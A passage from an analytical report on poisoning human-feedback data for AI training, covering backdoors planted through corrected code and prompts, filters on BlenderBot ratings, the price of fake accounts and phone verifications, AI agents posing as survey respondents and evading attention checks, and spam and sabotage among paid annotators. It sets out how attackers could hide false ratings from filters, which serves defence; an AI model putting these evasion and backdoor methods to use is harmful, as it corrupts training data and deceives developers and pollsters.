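Sampling makes a fixed-count attack as expensive as a fixed-share one, because the attacker has to submit enough poisoned ratings to make up for those the developer leaves out. The audit takes 150 to 250 hours however many ratings are collected, provided the checker recognises the poisoned ones. The developer loses the information in the unused ratings, which matters most for rare subjects and small groups of users. A developer that lets its training set grow with the number of ratings loses this protection.

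### Attacks through corrected code and prompts

Users of coding assistants often correct the code a model suggests, and some developers train on the corrections. An attacker can then write the text the model will learn, which gives more control than clicking thumbs up or down. Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) tested this in *FDI*. They trained a code-completion model with 350 million parameters in five rounds, using public code in place of user feedback. Nine poisoned samples among 85,082 in the last round were enough to plant three different backdoors, which worked in 21%, 29% and 69% of attempts. With 0.1% of the samples poisoned, each worked at least 94% of the time.

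The backdoors weakened when later training rounds were clean. When Sun and colleagues poisoned 0.01% of the first round only, all three backdoors had stopped working by the third round. At 1%, they still worked between 31% and 96% of the time after four clean rounds. An attacker who can add only a few poisoned samples must therefore keep adding them at each update.

Sun and colleagues estimate that about 10 accounts could attack a service with 100,000 users, if every account gives the same amount of feedback. At $100 a year for a subscription, that would cost $1,000, and the attacker could resell the accounts afterwards. The estimate assumes that the attacker needs 0.01% of the feedback at any scale, although the experiment used only one size of training round. If the number of poisoned samples matters rather than their share, nine could be enough on a much larger service too.

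Automatic filters did poorly in these tests. Sun and colleagues tried three of them with 1% of the data poisoned, which should have made the poison easier to find. The filter that caught the most poison found 55% of it in its best case, but it also discarded 46% of the clean data. Another discarded only 2% of the clean data and caught 2–3% of the poison. Neither did much better than deleting the same share of samples at random.

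In *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) went further and studied an attacker who could supply only prompts, not ratings. They looked for prompts that led to toxic answers that a reward model scored highly, so that reinforcement learning would encourage such answers whenever a chosen name appeared. With 1% of 4,000 prompts poisoned, the average toxicity of Llama 2's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.078 without the name and 0.254 with it. A weaker version of the attack raised toxicity by only 27%.

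Users supplied an average of about 38 prompts each for InstructGPT, and Chen and colleagues calculate that 2 to 10 attackers could have supplied 1% of its 4,000 to 20,000 prompts. Supplying 1% of a set of 10 million prompts would take about 2,700 attackers. A search for dishonest ratings would not find them, because their ratings are honest. The developer would have to examine the prompts or correct the reward model.

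### Removing users instead of ratings

Meta faced these problems with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) used 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the chatbot's first three and a half months. The researchers classed a conversation as adversarial if it contained enough offensive or otherwise flagged messages, and about a quarter of the conversations did.

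The ratings were unreliable even without a deliberate attack. Crowdworkers judged about 90% of the answers that users had liked to be good, compared with 83% of answers that nobody had rated. But they also approved of many answers that users had disliked, from 38% of those marked off-topic to 71% of those disliked for unlisted reasons. Weighting these rates by how often users gave each reason shows that crowdworkers disagreed with about half of all thumbs-down ratings. A defender who removed every disputed rating would discard much honest feedback.

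Meta's researchers therefore judged each user by all of that user's ratings together. They divided the ratings into several parts, trained a model on all but one, and used it to predict the ratings in the part they had left out. They repeated this for every part, so each rating was predicted by a model that had not been trained on it. If too large a share of a user's ratings differed from the predictions, they removed everything that user had contributed.

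This takes no human labour beyond setup. The developer trains the checking model once for each part, and the model can be small. Xu and colleagues used one with 400 million parameters to filter ratings for a chatbot with 175 billion. The computation needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of ratings.

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, had tested the method on a simpler task, in which users labelled messages as safe or unsafe. Each training set had 200 messages, about ten per user, and half the users were trolls, the researchers' term for malicious contributors. Ordinary trolls reversed 80% of their labels. Other trolls submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and labelled them all safe. The table shows the error rate of the final classifier.

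| Data removed | No trolls | Ordinary trolls | Trolls labelling hidden unsafe messages as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| All labels from suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Suspicious users, then suspicious labels from the rest | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Every poisoned label, and no others | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Removing whole users did worse than removing single labels, because it also discarded the fifth of the trolls' labels that were correct and some honest users. The combination worked best against ordinary trolls. It found 83% of the poisoned labels, but 46% of the labels it removed were not poisoned.

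Every filter made the classifier worse when trolls labelled hidden unsafe messages as safe. Removing suspicious users eliminated 63% of the poisoned labels and no honest ones, but the error rate still rose from 21% to 38%. Ju and colleagues suspect this was partly because there were no correctly labelled messages of the same kind, so the classifier could not learn to recognise them even after the filter had removed most of the false labels.

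Ju and colleagues also tried a related method on 527 messages from real BlenderBot conversations. It combined each message's score with the average score of the same user's other messages, and it identified bad messages better than the message's score alone did. But the bad messages were rude or useless ones, which are probably easier to recognise than dishonest ratings.

On the actual BlenderBot ratings, removing suspicious users raised the reward model's accuracy modestly, from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training instead on 22,928 crowdworker labels gave 88.8%, and adding the filtered ratings to those labels gave 89.2%. Nobody knew how many users were malicious, so these figures cannot measure what share of them the filter caught.

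The user ratings seem to have been worth little. A model trained on only 1,931 crowdworker labels scored 82.5% on a separate test, while one trained on about 80,000 user ratings scored 80.7%. Three people usually judged each message, so at $1 a judgment the crowdworker labels would cost about $5,800. That is less than it would cost to check a tenth of the user ratings by hand. The comparison somewhat favours the crowdworker labels, because other crowdworkers supplied the test answers. Paid labels may also fail to reflect what real users want.

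### How many ratings it takes to judge a user

A user's record becomes more informative as it grows, because chance disagreements average out. Suppose the checking model disagrees with 20% of an honest user's ratings and with 80% of those from an attacker who reverses every rating. The developer removes anyone with whom the model disagrees more than half the time. If the disagreements are independent, the filter makes these mistakes:

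| Ratings per user | Honest users removed | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 6% | 6% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

An attacker can avoid the filter by being honest most of the time. If only one rating in ten is false, the model disagrees with 26% of the attacker's ratings, which is much closer to the honest 20%. The number of ratings r that the developer needs to tell them apart, with a 5% chance of each kind of mistake, is about

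r ≈ [1.645 × (√(0.20 × 0.80) + √(0.26 × 0.74)) / (0.26 − 0.20)]² ≈ 530

By then, the account has given 53 false ratings. An attacker who needs 200 could spread them across 20 accounts, each giving 10 false ratings and 90 honest ones, which would keep every account well below the point at which the filter becomes reliable. The attacker would have to submit 1,800 honest ratings to do this.

An attacker can avoid even that work by using fresh accounts. If 200 accounts give one false rating each, the developer has no other ratings from those accounts to help it judge the false ones. It could ignore accounts until they have given, for example, 20 ratings, but it would then lose feedback from honest people who rarely rate. BlenderBot users gave only about two ratings in each conversation that had any. Such a rule would make the attacker buy fewer accounts and give more honest ratings from each.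 Whether that is cheaper than using many fresh accounts depends on the price of an account.

Newer evidence that long rating records help comes from Community Notes, the system in which users of the social network X rate explanatory notes on posts. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) reports a test on 172,780 people who had each given at least 50 ratings. The researchers altered the records of 1,000 of them so that they voted by ideology, voted at random or rated everything helpful. The honest rater received the higher reliability score in 96% of pairs of one honest and one corrupted rater.

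Even with that accuracy, the developer gets many false alarms when attackers are rare. A cut-off that caught 90% of the corrupted raters and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would remove 900 corrupted raters and about 17,000 honest ones. The corrupted raters in this test also did not try to look honest.

A long record doesn't help much if the checking model has learned the attacker's claim. If only the attacker's accounts rate answers about an invented animal, and the developer divides the ratings into five parts at random, about 80% of the attacker's ratings will be used to train the model that checks the rest. That model will tend to predict a thumbs up for the false answers, so the attacker's accounts will look reliable. Training the checking model only on trusted crowdworkers' labels would prevent this, but the model would still have no basis for evaluating the claim unless a crowdworker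 happened to label an answer about that animal.

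## What false accounts and AI-generated respondents cost

An attacker who wants to submit 200 false ratings can use 200 fresh accounts, or hide the ratings among 1,800 honest ones on 20 accounts. At $0.26 an account, the 200 accounts cost $52 and the 20 accounts cost $5.20, but the honest ratings add $480 if a person earning $16 an hour spends a minute on each. Fresh accounts are therefore cheaper unless an account costs more than about $2.67. If a language model gives the honest ratings instead, at no more than a cent each, they add at most $18, and the 20 accounts are cheaper if an account costs more than $0.10. The protection offered by a filter that scores contributors therefore depends on the price of an account and the price of a plausible answer.

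Other defences also depend on the price of an account. A rate limit makes the attacker buy more accounts, as in the leaderboard cost formula. After a ban, the attacker has to buy a replacement and loses any reputation the old account had earned through honest work. Majority voting is especially sensitive to extra accounts. Suppose a developer sends each item to three accounts chosen at random and keeps the majority label. An attacker with 1% of the accounts controls the majority on 0.03% of items. An attacker with 10% controls it on 2.8% of items, more than ninety times as many.

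### Why someone has to vouch for an account

Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that in a computer network without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, one participant can always pass as several, except under conditions too strict for any large system. Much of the argument also applies to websites.

One way to limit false accounts is to make each newcomer solve a puzzle that takes computing power. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can solve ρ puzzles at once and pass as ρ participants. Everyone also has to solve their puzzles at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker can solve puzzles one after another on the same computer and collect any number of identities. CAPTCHAs at sign-up aren't simultaneous, so one person can solve a hundred of them in an afternoon.

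Letting existing members vouch for newcomers doesn't prevent false identities. If newcomers need q members to vouch for them, attackers who control q accepted identities can vouch for as many false ones as they like. Even a single attacker with minimal resources can present a new identity to each group of q members in turn, unless all members run their tests at the same time. With 10,000 honest members and q set to five, that attacker could obtain 2,000 identities.

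A website's operator can act as the authority, but it seldom knows who its visitors are. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each person gets only one identity. In practice this takes a manual or in-person check, which may be slow and expensive in a large system. Someone also has to find and cancel stolen identities. Many sites instead send a code to a phone number and rely on phone companies to keep numbers scarce. Douceur warned that relying on another organization in this way can fail when that organization changes its system for unrelated reasons.

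### What a phone verification costs

Companies with thousands of SIM cards sell temporary use of phone numbers, which buyers use to receive verification codes and open accounts. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks their prices. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the researchers identified 17 vendors, took the ten with the most web traffic, and kept those that published their prices and stock and sold verifications of comparable quality. A script collects the prices, and the index averages them, giving more weight where more verifications are in stock. At its launch in July 2024, the index covered 546 platforms, including OpenAI, and 198 countries and regions.

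The table shows average prices for the year to July 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (December 2025) summarises the study in *Science* that reported them. The last column gives the cost, at these prices, of the 2,060 accounts needed to move a model from fifth to first place on Chatbot Arena when each account is limited to 100 interactions.

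| Country of the phone number | Average price | 2,060 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $165 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $206 |
| United States | $0.26 | $536 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $6,674 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $10,156 |

A working account can cost more than the listed price. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If a buyer paid $0.26 for every attempt, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first vendor and less than $0.29 from the second. Much of the difference came from the type of SIM. Virtual numbers are cheap, but many platforms now block them, whereas a physical SIM looks like an ordinary customer's. Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) notes that the platform may also block the account later.

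Phone numbers from Japan and Australia are expensive because SIM cards cost more there and the rules require photo ID. But those rules protect only services that require a local number. If a chatbot or leaderboard accepts numbers from any country, an attacker can buy them where they are cheapest, and excluding the cheap countries would shut out their honest users. National bans have the same limit. After Russia banned registering accounts for other people, vendors stopped selling Russian verifications in September 2025, but vendors operating from Russia still sell numbers from other countries.

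A platform's own vetting may also raise the price. Reuters reports that a US number costs about $3 if it works on WhatsApp and $0.08 if it works on X. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, suggests that stricter vetting may explain the difference. Demand also affects the price of WhatsApp verifications, which rose by an average of 15% in the month before national elections. But vendors list millions of US and British verifications, so an order for 2,060 would probably not raise the price.

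### What a plausible answer costs

False accounts also need answers that look human. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) described a program that fills in surveys using a commercial language model. The program gives the model an invented age, education, income and home state, along with its earlier answers so that later ones are consistent. It can also imitate reading times, mouse movements and typing mistakes.

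Westwood gave the program 20 standard attention checks, which are simple tasks meant to catch people who aren't reading. He repeated each one 300 times. The program made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also declined 97.7% of the tasks that are easy for language models and hard for people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly.

The program completed each survey for about $0.05, and a standard survey pays a person $1.50. A cheat could therefore keep about 97% of the payment, and someone with a political aim could profit while distorting a poll. When Westwood added an instruction to favour the Republican Party, the program chose the Republican candidate in 97.3% of trials, up from 38.3%. The party affiliations it reported hardly changed, so they would not have exposed it.

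In seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, between 10 and 52 false responses would have changed which candidate led. Putting the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97. The polls averaged 1,599 respondents, so 10 to 52 is roughly 0.6% to 3% of a poll. Reversing the same percentage lead in a poll ten times larger would take ten times as many false responses, so this is a fixed-share attack like the one on the leaderboard.

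To save time, Westwood generated the trial answers without using the slower part of the program that operates the survey page. The 99.8% therefore measures the quality of the answers and provides little evidence about whether the program could work in a browser unnoticed. An attacker would also need accounts on a survey panel, and the panel would have to select those accounts.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who use AI to help with their answers, programs that complete a survey when a person gives them the link, and programs that operate on a panel with no human involvement. Their main objection is that Westwood demonstrated only the second kind. To stay on a well-run panel, his program would also need a credible account history and would have to get past checks on its device and on patterns across many surveys. They also complain that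 Westwood withheld the code, although he released the code that generates the answers and withheld the scripts that submit them, to prevent misuse.

Two of the five authors have ties to Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants. Andrew Gordon works there, and David Rothschild used to advise it. *PNAS*, the journal that published Westwood's study, rejected the reply in May 2026. The objection is still reasonable, but it shifts the defence from checking answers to checking accounts, so the defence again depends on the price of an identity.

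### How well platforms catch AI respondents

Prolific has built a check that looks for signs of automation while someone takes a survey. It caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Five agents, including one that Prolific had designed to avoid detection, took the survey 25 times each. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) compared the check with other methods on the same survey.

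| Method | AI surveys caught | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's check | 100% | 0% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% |
| reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% |
| Questions people shouldn't be able to answer | 47% | 31% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |

The tool wrongly flagged none of the 124 people in the test, but its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4%, by the same arithmetic as the random-audit rule. At that rate, a service with a million honest users would wrongly flag about 24,000 of them. The people in the test were also among Prolific's highest-rated participants, who may be easier to recognise as human than the average visitor. Westwood notes that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and objects that outsiders cannot test the tool because the company has not released it to them.

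Estimates of how many survey respondents are AI agents vary widely. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected agents in 11–16% of responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer on every other platform. Most of these looked like older scripted bots. Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used different tests on seven platforms. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of the online participants who failed may have been careless people, who are probably more common online than in a supervised room.

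More direct evidence comes from workers who let researchers link their ChatGPT histories to their records on a survey platform. Guntuku (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, examined 712,930 submissions and found AI assistance in only 1%, with no detectable rise over more than three years. Five per cent of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The platform almost always paid for assisted submissions, even when the instructions banned AI. Workers who cheated heavily may have been less willing to share their histories.

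AI use by survey respondents can vary widely between platforms. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 people in mid-2025 and found signs of AI use in fewer than 10% of responses on Prolific and more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. None of the participants used an agent to operate the browser, but such agents were not yet widely available.

Since then the tools have become cheaper and easier to set up. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, tested nine agents on one survey, 40 times each. Three ran on the researchers' own computer and cost only the electricity, and the others cost between $0.04 and $1.81 a survey. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught them all. Written answers distinguished agents from people much better than timing, mouse actions or self-ratings did.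 The locally run agents had the most human-looking behaviour but the least human-looking writing.

### From surveys to model feedback

A preference click is easier to fake than a survey because it contains no writing. A language model can make the choice for less than a cent and would probably pass most gold questions, which work much like attention checks. In Guntuku's data, half of the AI-assisted submissions involved fixed-choice answers, which the platform's detector for written answers did not cover.

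Contributors who write their own prompts leave more evidence. A chat service can compare a suspicious rating with the user's wording, the rest of the conversation and months of earlier activity. But a model can also write ordinary conversations. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that agents imitating a whole person brought the accuracy of text detectors closer to chance, though combining several behavioural clues still improved detection.

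The share of AI respondents on paid survey panels is a poor guide to the share of false ratings in a chat product, because chat services don't pay users for a thumbs-up. AI-generated feedback also isn't necessarily poisoned. An annotator who uses a chatbot to compare responses and save time gives the developer the chatbot's preferences, which may be biased but don't necessarily serve an attacker's goal.

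The poll figures are the least applicable to human feedback. Fifty false responses can reverse a poll's result because the sample is small and the race is close, but the same number among a million ratings would probably matter only in an attack where the number of false ratings needed doesn't grow with the dataset.

### Who pays for stronger identity checks

Some survey companies already ask for more than a phone code. Verasight requires a US mobile number from a paid carrier and compares each person's details with public records. CloudResearch requires a government ID and a matching selfie on its Connect panel. It argues that an attacker would need stolen identities or compromised accounts, which are harder to get in bulk. Both companies are describing their own products, and neither says how much it would cost to get past the checks.

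| Check | Operator | Honest contributors | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent to any phone | A text message per account | Little effort for anyone with a phone | $0.08 to $4.93 per account, depending on the country |
| Paid-carrier number and public records | Access to the records | Exclusion if the records are missing or wrong | A suitable SIM and a real person's details |
| Government ID and selfie | A document check per person, and safe storage | Time, loss of privacy, exclusion without ID | A stolen identity, or a verified person's account |
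| Paid subscription | Loss of feedback from free users | Nothing extra for subscribers | The subscription price |

Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, reports that the Pew Research Center surveyed 11,114 American adults in November 2024 and tried three ways of removing bogus respondents. One was an identity check that matched people to voter records, which made the estimates less accurate because it also removed genuine respondents. A developer could make the same mistake by excluding people without the right documents, whose preferences might differ from everyone else's.

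Westwood believes the technology to verify that respondents are real people exists and only the will to use it is missing, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). He is more cautious in his paper, where he warns about privacy and technical obstacles and notes that a check at the start doesn't guarantee that the same person completes the survey. Verified people can also sell or lend their accounts, as some annotators do (see *Quality control at companies that sell human feedback*).

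Strong identity checks are cheap for a paid workforce. If 100 annotators split the labeling of 160,800 comparisons, each works 80 to 134 hours, and a half-hour identity interview adds less than 1% to that. Checking volunteers is much less favorable to the operator. The leaderboard dataset had 477,322 users, so a document check at an assumed $1 each would cost the operator about $477,000. The attacker needs only 2,060 accounts, so the check would add as much to the attacker's costs as to the operator's only if each verified account cost about $232 more than an ordinary one.

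The operator could verify only its most active users, but the attacker would then use unverified accounts, which would cost $5,356 in total with a limit of 10 interactions each. If verified accounts allow 100 interactions each, raising their price above $2.60, ten times the price of an unverified account, would not increase the attacker's cost, because unverified accounts would be cheaper per interaction.

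Checks that drive away honest contributors can also help the attacker. If an attack needs a fixed share of the votes and half the honest voters leave because they don't want to show ID, the attacker needs only about half as many rigged votes. The price of an account would then have to double to keep the attack as expensive as before. If an attack needs a fixed number of votes, growth of the service raises the operator's verification bill but not the attacker's expenses.

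A developer that trains on a fixed-size random sample of ratings could limit the cost of identity checks by drawing the sample first and asking only those contributors for identification. At $1 per check, a sample of 100,000 ratings would cost at most $100,000 to check, however many ratings the developer had collected. But the attacker would also need real identities only for the accounts drawn, and many honest people would probably ignore a request for their passport after giving a single thumbs-up.

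## Quality control at companies that sell human feedback

Much of the feedback that developers pay for comes from companies that recruit annotators, assign them tasks and check the results. One of them, Scale AI, helped OpenAI find the contractors for InstructGPT. Its later work for Google shows that much can go wrong even when contributors only want to be paid.

### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

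Scale's Bulba Experts program helped train Google's AI systems, and its contributors were supposed to be experts in the relevant fields. In June 2025, Sam Blum reported in the magazine Inc. on internal documents from March 2023 to April 2024. According to Landymore's summary in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors flooded the program with gibberish, false information and reasoning written by a chatbot.

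Gibberish is easy to recognise, but Scale had too few people to deal with it. A former queue manager, who reviewed and approved contributors' work, told Inc. that another team once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group, where they spammed every task. Former contractors said Scale often paid spammers anyway, and some of the spammers it caught came back by hiding their location.

Reading ten submissions from each of 800 people, at three to five minutes per submission, would take 400 to 670 hours and cost $6,400 to $10,700 at $16 an hour. This would expose anyone who submits only gibberish. Reading everything would cost far more, because someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer every 30 seconds produces 120 submissions an hour, which take a reviewer six to ten hours to check. The company therefore has to judge people by a sample of their work, and start again whenever someone it has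 removed returns under a new name.

Scale also tried cheaper measures. Memos told staff to reject or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. This takes no labour per item, but it shuts out every honest worker in those countries. Supervisors were also advised to use ZeroGPT, a program that estimates whether a chatbot wrote a text. The former queue manager said that Scale did no background checks and did not verify the degrees that clients required. Checking degrees costs money once per contributor rather than once per item.

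Scale's spokesperson said the report was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivery. Both accounts could be partly true, since reviewers may have discarded much of the spam before it reached Google. Outsiders cannot calculate what share of the spam Scale's checks caught, because they don't know how many spam items it caught or how many it missed.

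The news site Business Insider found that Scale had also left records on thousands of its contractors in public Google Docs, according to Ticong's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (2025). Spreadsheets labelled contractors as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", and anyone with the link could read them and sometimes edit them. A contractor who was cheating and had the link could have found out that Scale suspected them, and perhaps changed the label. Scale responded by turning off public sharing.

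None of these accounts describes a spammer who wanted Google's model to learn anything in particular. By the definition used here, the spammers' submissions were bad feedback but not poisoned items. A targeted attacker would do most of the work well, so reading ten submissions would probably not expose the attacker.

### The trade in annotators' accounts

Outlier, a platform owned by Scale, pays workers according to the wages in their country. An account registered in Europe or North America is therefore worth more than one registered in Kenya or India, and people trade accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes an undercover investigation of this trade.

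New workers on such platforms give their name, address, phone number, identity document and tax information. These checks confirm that the account holder exists, but someone else can then do the work. AlgorithmWatch's reporters, posing as a resident of Spain, met a man in an online group who claimed to obtain ten accounts a day. He wanted to open an Outlier account with their phone number and ID. They stopped when Outlier asked for a photo of the ID, so they did not learn whether the platform would have approved the account.

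The reporters also tried to buy an account that supposedly earned $35 an hour. The seller asked for $70, then another $30 for software to get past the fraud checks, and then $50 more. The reporters paid $100 before giving up and received nothing. In a second test, they posed as an account owner in Romania and offered workers 40% of the earnings. One worker replied that the owner of a Canadian account gave him 50%. Someone else offered access to an Indian account for $25.

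The seller wanted $150 in total, but the offer was probably a scam, so this may not be a real market price. It is far more than the $0.26 for a US phone verification, but less than the $232 or so at which document checks on Chatbot Arena's users would cost an attacker as much as the operator. An account that earns wages should also sell for more than one that only gives its owner a vote.

The wage-sharing arrangements matter more to an attacker than the sale price, because a worker who rents an account this way pays nothing in advance and receives part of the wages. Even someone who bought five accounts at $150 each would earn back the $750 after about 21 hours of work at $35 an hour. An attacker needs five accounts to poison 5% of the labels in a workforce of 100, if every label from those accounts is false, and buying them would remove the need to recruit accomplices.

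Hiding the false labels would still take a lot of work. If only one label in ten is false, the attacker needs 50 accounts that together label 80,400 comparisons, which takes 4,020 to 6,700 hours unless a chatbot does the honest labeling. Nobody in AlgorithmWatch's investigation showed any interest in what a model learned, and the workers who replied to the advertisement wanted the wages.

Platforms can make the trade in accounts more expensive by closing them. A man who managed a team of workers said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and that he could not work out why. Replacing them at the prices the reporters heard would cost between $1,000 and $6,000. An Outlier worker in Germany said the company was banning significantly more people. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity and monitors behaviour for signs of fraud, but it did not directly say whether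 it could be certain that the person who signed up was doing the work. Business Insider, quoted in Briefly's *AI training is booming*, found supposedly verified accounts still on sale on social media and messaging apps.

Account sharing also makes a contributor's history less useful to an auditor. Families sometimes share an account, so one record can mix careful and careless work. The auditor also cannot tell from the record which other accounts the same person uses.

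### Dismissals for using AI

By 2026, suppliers were checking some contributors much more closely. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Verge and New York Magazine, follows a writer who joined Mercor, another supplier of training data. An AI program interviewed her, and Mercor then required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. Her tasks took several hours each, and other workers reviewed the results.

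Contributors still cheated. In September 2026, Cox's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* reported that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. An internal document indicated that such projects can include more than ten thousand people. Cox's *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, published eight days earlier, describes how some contractors read a real ChatGPT conversation, summarise what the user wants, then rate and critique several answers.

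Other contractors review this work and look for signs of AI use, such as repetitive words, too many em dashes and very fast completion. Their instructions forbid AI detectors as unreliable and require reviewers to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. Reviewers may not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They also may not tell a worker what made them suspicious, because that would help cheats hide their AI use.

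Scale had recommended an automatic detector, but these projects relied on human judgment, which is much more expensive. Some such assignments pay more than $50 an hour, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). At $50 an hour, a five-minute check costs about $4.17, while a judgment by a language model costs less than one cent. A weekly check of one item from each of 10,000 contractors would take 833 hours and cost about $42,000.

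Even this would miss a lot, because most of the signs appear only in written work. A contractor who asks a chatbot which answer is better and then clicks that answer leaves few clues apart from the time taken. One contractor told Cox that in a group of thousands, "there are tons that have been caught", but this doesn't show how many were not. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. OpenAI declined to comment.

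Most of these people seem to have wanted to save effort, but Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked for several AI companies and admitted to sabotage. The contractor sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes deliberately chose the worst one, but doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters, and was probably right. If 300 people share the work equally, each supplies about 0.3% of the ratings. The contractor described no trigger or particular behaviour for the model to learn, and Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip 25% of labels in their general attack without a trigger.

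### Mistaken accusations

The dismissed worker whom Cox quotes received a letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work, and then admitted to having used AI. Workers elsewhere have complained of unfair treatment. Handshake AI, another supplier, suspended five contractors on OpenAI projects without warning and withheld thousands of dollars in pay, according to Briefly's *Some contractors who worked on OpenAI projects say Handshake AI is withholding*. Handshake's reasons included discrepancies in the contractors' credentials, work from outside the United States and tasks that took three to four times as long as its benchmarks. At least one contractor disputed the company's claims. Bitter (2026), in *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours*, also reports opaque dismissals. Scale's own files listed contractors it had "mistakenly banned".

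The time a worker takes is ambiguous evidence of dishonesty. Reviewers may suspect a fast worker of using AI, and a company may accuse a slow one of claiming too many hours. But an honest expert could be fast because they know the subject well, or slow because they check every reference.

Even a fairly accurate reviewer can accuse many innocent people. Suppose 500 of 10,000 contractors use AI, and reviewers identify 80% of them but also wrongly accuse 2% of the honest workers. The company then dismisses 400 cheats and 190 honest workers, so nearly a third of the people it dismisses are innocent. Explaining the reasons for a dismissal would help honest workers defend themselves, but it would also teach cheats how to avoid detection. A second reviewer could reduce mistakes but would require more labour.

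### What a second expert opinion costs

Checks that require professional knowledge cost much more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists advertised rates in October 2026 of up to $400 an hour for lawyers, $170 for physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. The headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives an even higher figure. These are wages, and the developer presumably pays the supplier more.

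The table gives the wages for checking a dataset of 100,000 items at half an hour per check. The two audits follow the random-audit rule with perfect sensitivity.

| Checker | Hourly wage | Audit if 1% of items are poisoned (300 checks) | Audit if 250 items are poisoned (1,200 checks) | Second opinion on every item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker | $16 | $2,400 | $9,600 | $800,000 |
| Software engineer | $120 | $18,000 | $72,000 | $6 million |
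| Physicist | $170 | $25,500 | $102,000 | $8.5 million |
| Lawyer | $400 | $60,000 | $240,000 | $20 million |

A second opinion on every item may double the bill because the second expert has to read and think through the same material. If a lawyer needs half an hour to compare two pieces of legal advice, each judgment costs $200. The developer also needs a third opinion when the first two disagree, which would happen on 10–21% of items if lawyers disagreed as often as the experts who rechecked Arena votes. The total would then be 2.1 to 2.2 times the original bill.

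The extra cost is lower when an expert reviews an answer instead of writing a second one. A legal answer that takes three hours to write costs $1,200, and a half-hour review adds $200, or 17%. But a reviewer who starts from a finished answer may accept a plausible mistake they would not have made themselves.

Cheaper checkers could save money even if they miss more and so have to check more items. A lawyer earns 25 times as much as the crowdworker in the table, so for equally long checks the lawyer's audit is cheaper only if the lawyer is more than 25 times as likely to recognise a poisoned item. This could well be true of a subtle error in legal advice, but probably not of gibberish. The comparison leaves out false alarms, which an expert may have to sort out afterwards.

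A second opinion or a majority vote doesn't help much if the contributors secretly use the same chatbot. Their answers will tend to agree even when the chatbot is wrong, so the developer will have paid two or three experts for one chatbot's answer.

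## Curating crowd ratings with a fixed amount of expert checking

Developers can work out which contributors to trust and rely on their ratings for items that no expert has checked, instead of paying for a second opinion on every item. In the most favourable theoretical result, the amount of expert checking needed stays the same however many items the crowd rates.

### Gold questions

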